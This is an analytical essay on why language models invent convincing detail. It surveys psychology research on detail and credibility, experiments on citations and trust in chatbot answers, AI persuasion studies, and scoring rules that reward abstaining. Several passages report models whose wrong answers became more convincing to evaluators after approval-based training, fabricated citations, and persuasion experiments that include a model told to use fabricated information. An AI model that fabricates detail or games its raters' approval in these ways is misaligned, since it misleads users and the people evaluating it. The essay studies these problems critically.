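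Invented detail may be a side effect of imitating documents. Another possible explanation is that training makes such detail more common because it convinces the people who rate the answers. This explanation requires only that answers with convincing detail get higher scores, not that the model intends to persuade anyone.

Wen's results give some support to both. The model fabricated evidence before any reward model had scored it, which fits imitation, especially since it had already learned from examples of arguments. But imitation alone doesn't explain why its wrong answers became so much more convincing afterward. Models that the researchers trained with a reward for actual correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. So the change seems to depend on a reward that a model could earn by appearing correct.

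The two readings are also compatible, as the mathematics of preference training shows. Lamparth and colleagues give a standard formula for the result of ideal training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For two possible answers, it amounts to

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a fabricated quotation to 20% of its answers, that the quotation raises the reward by 1, and that β is 0.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, and the model now adds the quotation 65% of the time. Imitation determined that the model could write such a quotation at all, and the reward determined how often it did. If the quotation didn't affect the reward, the rate would stay at 20%.

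To test this directly, researchers could give the same prompts to a base model and to versions from each later stage of training, then count the dates, names, numbers and sources in true and false answers. If training rewards detail for being convincing, detail should increase most where raters can't easily check it. It should not increase when raters find it convincing if it is only a side effect.

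Naboulsi's comparison of base models with their post-trained versions comes closest, because it measures one kind of detail. He found a sharp rise in citations, which shows that post-training can greatly increase documentary detail, but not that citations became common because they persuaded anyone. Training on example answers with neat references could have the same effect without any ratings. The comparison also covers only citations, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes dates more exact or adds investigations and resignations to a false story.

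## Does detail make people believe other people?

Training on people's ratings can reward invented detail for being convincing only if people find such detail convincing. Psychologists tested this with accounts of crimes and accidents decades before ChatGPT. Their results suggest that even trivial details can change a verdict, but only in some circumstances.

### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave mock jurors written court cases in which witnesses contradicted each other, and varied how much detail each witness gave. In a case about a car that had hit a pedestrian, the relative amount of detail on each side influenced which witnesses the jurors found credible and how much they blamed each party. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail the prosecution's witness gave influenced judgments of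 guilt. Some jurors inferred that a witness who gave more detail had a better memory for both the trivial details and the culprit.

Bell and Loftus published two more experiments in 1989, with 424 students. Bell describes the second in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* A prosecution witness said the defendant was the culprit, and a defense witness said he was not. The defense witness also said the culprit had dropped "a few store items" in one version and "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in the other. The candy and soda had no bearing on who committed the crime.

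When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the candy and soda, the extra detail had no statistically significant effect. In another version, a lawyer did ask, and the prosecution witness could not remember them. Of the students who read that version, 47% voted guilty if the defense witness had been vague and 6% if she or he had named the items. The students also thought the detailed witness had a better memory for the culprit's face. The detail seems to have mattered because it showed that one witness remembered more than the other.

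A witness's memory for detail can be a poor guide to whether they identified the right person. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details. Perhaps a witness who is studying a thief's face pays less attention to what the thief is carrying.

The effect also doesn't always appear. In 1994 Bell and Jones reported four studies in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest people thought a speaker was. These studies don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because a witness who remembers the brand of a soda can seem attentive without seeming honest. But they are a good reason not to assume that trivial detail makes every speaker more believable.

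### The conjunction fallacy

Detail can also make an event seem more likely when there is no witness to trust or doubt. In the best-known demonstration, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a philosophy student. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

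Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how well it matches their picture of someone. The feminist movement fits Linda and bank work doesn't, so adding the movement makes the description fit her better. When they described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. To have this effect, therefore, the extra detail needs to fit something the reader already believes.

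Experts made the error too. Doctors ranked how likely various symptoms were for a patient with a blood clot in the lung and for similar patients. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. In 1980, after the tennis player Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 72% of 93 people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match in the next year's final than to lose the first set.

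One objection is that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman replaced the phrase with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the error. They also asked 62 doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

Another objection is that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech. To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which makes it less likely to appear but closer to the die's proportions. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

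The error rate still depends on how the question is worded. It was 56% when people chose which statement about Linda to bet $10 on, and 36% among graduate students with statistical training who rated both statements. Tversky and Kahneman also found far fewer errors when they asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Some critics therefore think much of the effect comes from how people understand the question.

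### Causes and motives

False stories about real people often include causes, motives and consequences, as did some of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. In one, students read about a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked the likelihood of various findings from a police investigation. One group's list included the finding that he had killed an employee, while another group's list added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police". In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second.

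Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make an action seem more likely if the motive explains the action, seems fairly likely on its own, and isn't the first one that comes to mind. Adding a cause had a similar effect in their forecasting problems. The flood estimates come from 245 students, and the others from 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. All the estimates were for events in 1983.

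| Event | Added cause | Average estimate without the cause | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

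Each person saw only one version of an event. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the first group could therefore have read the question as "suspension but no invasion", because their version didn't mention an invasion.

The result is also less clearly an error because separate groups gave the two estimates. Reading about an invasion might reasonably lead someone who had not considered one to raise their estimate of a diplomatic break, and no single forecaster gave contradictory estimates. But someone reading a false story is in a similar position, since they see only the detailed version and never the bare claim.

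These experiments give more reason to expect an effect from an invented investigation than from an invented date. In another problem, 58% of students thought it more likely that a man picked at random from a survey had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29%. An investigation is connected to an accusation, much as age is connected to heart attacks. The date "14 March" has no such connection, so if it persuades readers, it probably does so in another way, such as by suggesting that the writer has a source.

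Tversky and Kahneman warn that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only make the full story less probable. They quote a character in the comic opera *The Mikado* who says that such details lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

### Guessing as a trade-off

Some philosophers think people who make the conjunction error are doing something sensible. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2022) gives the example of Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of the applicants with the same choices, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, while "not Yale" is an odd one even though it is right 62% of the time.

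Dorst and Mandelkern's explanation is that people want a guess to be both accurate and informative. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) defines accuracy as the probability that the guess is right, and specificity as the number of possible answers it rules out. The table multiplies the two as an illustration, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern's own formula lets people give specificity more or less weight.

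| Guess | Probability of being right | Schools ruled out | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yale or Harvard" | 0.68 | 2 | 1.36 |
| "Yale" | 0.38 | 3 | 1.14 |
| "Yale, Stanford or NYU" | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "Not Yale" | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| "One of the four" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two natural-sounding guesses score highest, and the certain one scores zero. Dorst and Mandelkern apply the same idea to the conjunction fallacy. "Feminist bank teller" is a little less likely to be true of Linda than "bank teller", but it gives more information about her, so it can be the better guess.

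In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) propose that a guess is a compressed message about everything the speaker thinks might happen, not just a bet on one outcome. In four experiments, their models accurately predicted how people make and interpret guesses. The proposal also explains why people dislike empty guesses such as "Some country will win the World Cup".

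The bets help test this reply, because an informative answer earns nothing extra in a bet. If people make the error because they want to be informative, betting should reduce it. In the Linda problem, the error rate fell from 85% to 56%, which gives the reply some support. But more than half still made the error, and so did most of the students who bet real money on the die. Being informative may be such a strong habit that people keep doing it when it costs them money, representativeness may cause some of the errors, or both may be true.

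### What liars leave out

Trusting a detailed account is often reasonable, because truthful accounts of past events tend to contain more detail. According to *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* (Sporer and Masip, 2023), the 19th-century German jurist Carl Mittermaier advised courts to give more credence to a witness who could supply the smallest side details. Modern research partly supports him. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* cites a meta-analysis in which the total amount of detail appears to be the best verbal sign of whether someone is telling the truth.

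One reason liars give less detail is that inventing it takes effort. Another is that somebody might check it. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* describes the liar's dilemma. People tend to believe detailed accounts, so a liar wants to give plenty of detail, but every detail that an investigator can check might expose the lie. Liars can get around this by giving details that nobody can check. The Roman orator Quintilian recommended this in the first century, and suggested attributing words to the dead, who can't deny saying them.

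Checkable details include things done with a named person, recorded on camera, or confirmed by a receipt or phone record. In a meta-analysis of 14 studies, liars gave fewer of these details than truth-tellers, with a standardized difference of 0.42. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more checkable detail than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gap can be much larger in a single study, such as *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, where truth-tellers mentioned an average of 6.09 checkable sources and liars mentioned 2.66.

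Details that nobody can check are much less useful for telling liars from truth-tellers. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons in which liars did not give more uncheckable detail than truth-tellers, although *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* argues that liars pad their accounts with it. The difference between the two groups seems to come from checkable details, which could get a liar caught.

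The cue also works better when people expect their account to be checked. When interviewers ask for checkable details, truth-tellers add more of them than liars do, which widens the gap between the two groups. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026) likewise describes liars as leaving out checkable falsehoods, especially when they expect someone to verify their account.

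Bayes' rule shows what happens when these restraints disappear:

new odds that the account is true = old odds × P(detail if true) ÷ P(detail if false).

As a made-up example, suppose an account has a 50% chance of being true, and 60% of truthful speakers name someone who could confirm it. If only 20% of liars do so, hearing a name raises the probability that the account is true to 75%. But if inventing a name takes no effort and nobody will check it, liars may name someone just as often as truthful speakers, in which case hearing a name would leave the probability at 50%.

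A language model is close to the second case, because it can invent a name without effort and faces no punishment if someone checks. The false story about Jonathan Turley cited a newspaper article, which anyone could check. A human liar following Quintilian's advice would have left out the citation. The ratio for chatbots may not be exactly 1, since it depends on how much detail their true and false answers contain, which is still an open question.

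Detail is only a modest guide to honesty even among people. Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023) note in *All mouth and trousers?* that counting details makes more sense for accounts of events than for opinions. Details are also hard to count during an interview, because researchers usually count them from a transcript. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* cites a meta-analysis in which people who could only hear a speaker judged honesty correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for people who could only see one.

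Knowing the verbal signs of lying may not help people much in recognizing lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people which signs they thought indicated lying, then had them rate the credibility of true and false stories. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs rated the true stories as slightly more credible, but the accuracy of their beliefs was not linked to how they rated the false stories.

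### Choosing how exact to be

These studies mostly count details. A listener may also take an exact answer as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, which is reasonable if people are less exact when they know less.

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) mentions a study in which people described a filmed robbery. Their descriptions were about 90% accurate right after the film and still about 90% accurate after 40 days, because they had become less specific.

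Listeners don't want speakers to be too vague. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fit a model in which accuracy and informativeness both add to an estimate's appeal, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is almost certain to be right, but it is too vague to be useful.

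In the first experiment by Goldsmith and colleagues, 40 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions twice, once precisely and once more coarsely. For example, they gave a 2-year and a 10-year period for the fall of the Berlin Wall. They then imagined that they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give for each question.

The students chose the exact answer 41% of the time, and 59% of all the answers they chose were right. If they had always chosen the exact answer, 32% would have been right, compared with 75% if they had always chosen the coarse one. The exact answer was right 50% of the time when they chose it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the coarse answer instead. A listener would therefore have had some reason to take exactness as a sign of knowledge, though half of the exact answers they gave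 were wrong.

In a second experiment, 32 students also rated their confidence. Their average confidence in the exact answers was 45%, but only 28% of those answers were right. They were better calibrated on the coarse answers, with 71% confidence and 65% accuracy. At the same level of confidence, a coarse answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than an exact one. The students seemed to underestimate how much a wider range improves the chance of being right, which would lead them to give exact answers too often.

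Goldsmith and colleagues think people give an exact answer if their confidence in it passes some threshold, and a coarse one otherwise. In a third experiment, they varied the reward for a correct exact answer, which was 2 shekels for half of the questions and 5 for the other half. A correct coarse answer always earned 1 shekel, and any wrong answer lost 1. The higher reward raised the share of exact answers from 19% to 29% and lowered the estimated threshold from 74% confidence to 58%. Students' exact answers were right 45% of the time under the higher reward, compared with 65% under the lower one.

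### Answers too exact for the speaker's confidence

The simple rule predicts that people who know almost nothing will give extremely vague answers. Someone with no idea when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* should say something like "between 1880 and 1970". In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) doubted that people would do this, and let students choose any range they liked.

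In the first experiment, 24 students answered 20 moderately difficult and 20 very hard questions with numerical answers. Ackerman and Goldsmith told them to be as helpful as they would to a friend who had asked. The students could answer with a range, and could have made every answer as safe as they wanted by widening it, but they were right on only 37% of the hard questions, compared with 63% of the moderate ones. They were also less confident in their answers to the hard questions, so they knew these were riskier.

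Ackerman and Goldsmith then estimated each student's confidence threshold from how often the student gave answers at each level of confidence. The average threshold was 69%. On hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own threshold, compared with 27% on moderate ones. A second way of estimating the threshold gave higher figures but the same pattern.

Another experiment showed that a lack of knowledge causes this. Before the test, students read short texts that happened to contain the answers to half of the very hard questions, such as how many countries there are in Africa. On the questions covered by the texts, 25% of their answers fell below their threshold, compared with 45% on the rest.

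Ackerman and Goldsmith propose that people have minimum standards for both how confident they are in an answer and how informative it is. When they know enough, they can find an answer that meets both. When they don't, they often give a more specific answer that they are less confident in, to avoid sounding ridiculous. A speaker gets credit for an informative answer at once, but the listener may discover a mistake much later or never.

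This may also partly explain an earlier result. In a 1997 study, Yaniv and Foster asked people for ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time, but the ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time. The ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Psychologists usually call this overconfidence, but Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people also narrow their ranges to be informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith's students were overconfident and also gave answers they doubted.

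A third experiment repeated the first with 24 new students, who could also answer "don't know". The table compares the two groups.

| | Hard questions | Moderate questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Students had to answer** | | |
| Answers that were right | 37% | 63% |
| Below the student's own threshold | 45% | 27% |
| **Students could say "don't know"** | | |
| Questions they declined | 45% | 30% |
| Answers given that were right | 39% | 65% |
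| Below the student's own threshold | 20% | 15% |

Adding a "don't know" option greatly reduced the number of answers that students considered too doubtful, especially on hard questions, but the remaining answers were hardly more accurate. These figures imply that, for every 100 hard questions, wrong answers fell from about 63 to 34 and right answers fell from 37 to about 21. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that some doubtful answers remained because people are reluctant to admit ignorance too often.

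## Does detail make people believe AI systems?

Experiments on what makes AI systems believable have measured three reactions. People can think a statement is probably true (belief), expect a system's answers to be right in general (trust), or change an opinion, for example about a tax, without believing every claim in the argument. Several of these studies use "trust" for ratings of a single answer, which are closer to belief.

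### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which participants never saw. They chose many questions on which this probability was low, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

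In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher only about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

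In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, just a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." At each length, a third of the explanations expressed high confidence, a third medium and a third low, so the longer ones did not sound more certain overall.

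Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't. For short explanations against none, it was over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not how much confidence increased, which the paper shows only in a chart.

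Long explanations did not help people judge the answers. People rated the right answer higher in about 54% of pairs when they saw long explanations, compared with 57% when they saw no explanation. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

The experiment did not separate length from detail. A long explanation usually has more facts than a short one, but it also has more reasoning and repetition. In the paper's example about two colliding carts, one long explanation states the answer at the beginning and again at the end. Researchers could isolate the effect of detail by comparing explanations of equal length, one full of names and figures and the other full of padding.

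Most participants also knew too little about the exam subjects to catch mistakes. When they rejected the model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The result therefore applies best when readers don't know the subject well, which is often why they ask a chatbot.

### Adding citations to the same answer

Citations are easier to study in isolation because researchers can add them without changing a word of the answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected Google's AI-written answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, some participants saw these answers with clickable references and others saw them without. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy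 it was. Li and Aral measured trust by averaging the five ratings, with the bias scores reversed, so their measure mostly reflects belief in the answer.

References raised the average by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.13. This effect is well established in this sample, but tiny. References also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend.

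Within the group that saw references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered ratings by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references create trust even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test, since they replaced only one link per answer. The estimate for irrelevant links was also too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the whole benefit of having references.

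Li and Aral accidentally tested whether references raise trust in a wrong answer. A Google answer about how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between valid and invalid links because it was already wrong. References still raised trust in it, and it was one of only three answers out of nine with a statistically significant increase.

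Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations that had nothing to do with the answer. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others saw random pages from searches for other people's questions.

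Answers without citations averaged 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, so having a citation seems to matter more than having several.

Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised ratings by 0.39 points and that making the citations random reduced this gain by 0.27, which leaves random citations 0.13 points ahead of none. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their regression does not directly test the 0.13-point difference. It also treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

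The lower ratings for random citations are odd, because most participants would not have known that the citations were random. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If these checks alone explained the average drop of 0.27 points, ratings of the checked answers would have fallen by nearly 3 points, but the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. Some of the difference is probably due to chance differences between participants in the two groups. If so, a random citation may raise ratings about as much as a relevant one when nobody checks it.

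In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from showing sources. They gave 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high.

Source icons below the answer made no statistically significant difference to how accurate people thought it was. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because this study could easily miss an effect as small as theirs, and participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the links. People were also poor at spotting errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 on average and right answers 3.78.

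Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight AI users, one of whom said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". But a citation does not prove that an AI system did research, since ChatGPT has cited an article about Jonathan Turley that did not exist.

### Trust in the chatbot

Warren and colleagues also asked how much people would trust the chatbot's responses in general, which comes closer to trust in a system. Again, source icons made no significant difference compared with no icons. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked again. Trust now depended overwhelmingly on correctness, and it no longer mattered whether the screenshot had shown sources or any other sign of reliability.

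An irrelevant citation seems to reduce trust less. When participants in Ding's experiment checked a random citation, they did not rate the chatbot's next few answers significantly lower. There were few such cases, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. An irrelevant link is also weaker evidence of failure than a plain statement that the answer was wrong.

### Do readers check the sources?

In Ding's experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, though hovering over a citation number reveals only a web address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured similar behavior on several chatbots. Users interacted with references most on ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

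In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The 95% figure is compatible with the low rates of checking in experiments, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. People can also check without opening the chatbot's own sources, and the most common method in the survey was to look for more information online.

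Professionals may not be much more careful. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in research papers, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 said they cited papers it suggested without reading them.

People in Ding's experiment gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, since it found that people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to verify an answer with other sources. Readers who are inclined to believe a false citation may therefore be less likely to look it up.

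### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments in this area measured changes of opinion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

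In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. Some told it to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction, to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to appeal to moral values was less effective than the basic one.

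Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to make the model more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all the conditions in the studies, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

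The 0.30 points are an association, not the measured effect of adding one claim. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instruction to use facts did cause more persuasion, but it may also have changed the quality or tone of the arguments. In a companion study in Nature, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded people less when barred from making factual claims. This supports the idea that facts matter, although a model that can't use facts also has fewer arguments available.

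Information density counts a full date and a year alone as one claim each, so it doesn't measure how exact a claim is. None of the experiments in this section varied only the exactness of a date or number. The closest comparison is still the study in which mock jurors heard about Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi, but they were judging a human witness's memory.

### The cost in accuracy

A second model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other instructions to 62% with this one. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

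The number of false claims rose even faster, because GPT-4o also made more claims overall. It made over 25 per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. These averages imply roughly 10 false claims per conversation, compared with about 2. True claims also roughly doubled, from fewer than 8 to about 16, so the false claims may not be what made the conversations more persuasive.

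Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models themselves more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. In another, they trained a model on the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. The table shows the effects of these methods, along with two other comparisons. The first two rows combine results from a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

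| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Large Llama told to fabricate information, compared with told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

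The reward model scored replies only on how much they would change opinions. Using it raised persuasion, lowered accuracy, and added about one claim per conversation. This resembles the earlier finding that training on people's approval made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. However, the loss of accuracy here was small, and the much larger loss between the two versions of GPT-4o came from changes OpenAI made for its own reasons.

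The last row limits what these results show about false claims. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more false claims did not go with more persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. The amount of information seems to have mattered, but its falsity gave no advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were more likely a byproduct of producing so many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

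The test with fabricated information was weak because it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that invented most of its evidence might persuade people more, or less if some of its claims were absurd. False claims may still have persuaded people, even though they gave the model no advantage. If they were as persuasive as true claims, the number of false claims would make no difference between conversations with the same total number of claims, which is the pattern the researchers found. Participants may have been unable to tell true claims from false ones during a nine-minute conversation.

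## Do calibrated confidence and abstention reduce invented detail?

A well-calibrated model can still write a date that is almost certainly wrong, as in the bridge example. Calibration describes the model's probabilities, but the reader sees only the text. Developers have to train the model separately to express doubt in the text.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives some evidence that pretraining alone doesn't make models express more doubt about unfamiliar subjects. It tested small models that had only been pretrained, in English, Japanese and Classical Chinese, and counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "I don't know" in their answers. None of the models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar subjects than about subjects covered in their training text. The Japanese models were trained on Wikipedia, where statements of ignorance are rare, and expressed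 doubt in at most 0.7% of answers. The test used only 30 English and 10 Japanese questions.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Most tests give a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty and stating it in the question. The question gives a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

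p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold.

If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The table applies the rule to the bridge, along with an invented case exactly at the threshold.

| Answer | Probability of being right | Expected score | Better choice |
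|---|---|---|---|
| The year, when the question asks for the year | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| An answer exactly at the threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| A full date, when the question asks for one | 0.0025 | 0.0025 − 0.9975 × 3 = −2.99 | Abstain |

Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that popular benchmarks should adopt the rule, not just specialized tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for choosing between guessing and abstaining, because the size of the penalty determines which scores better. Once the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold the penalty implies.

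The paper acknowledges that people rarely state a threshold when they talk to a chatbot. The rule also has only three outcomes, so a model that abstains from giving the bridge's full date withholds the year too.

### Trials on four leading models

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They deducted 1 point for each wrong answer and tested each model twice, once without mentioning the scoring and once after explaining it. The explanation raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46.

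In all but one case, the models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

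Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make a model abstain. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the software replaces them with "I don't know". This should catch details that change between attempts, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but not a mistake the model makes every time. The following results, inferred from the published scores, are for questions that didn't mention the scoring.

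| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude, which already declined to answer often. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so in that case the researchers used a version that picks the better of the two answers.

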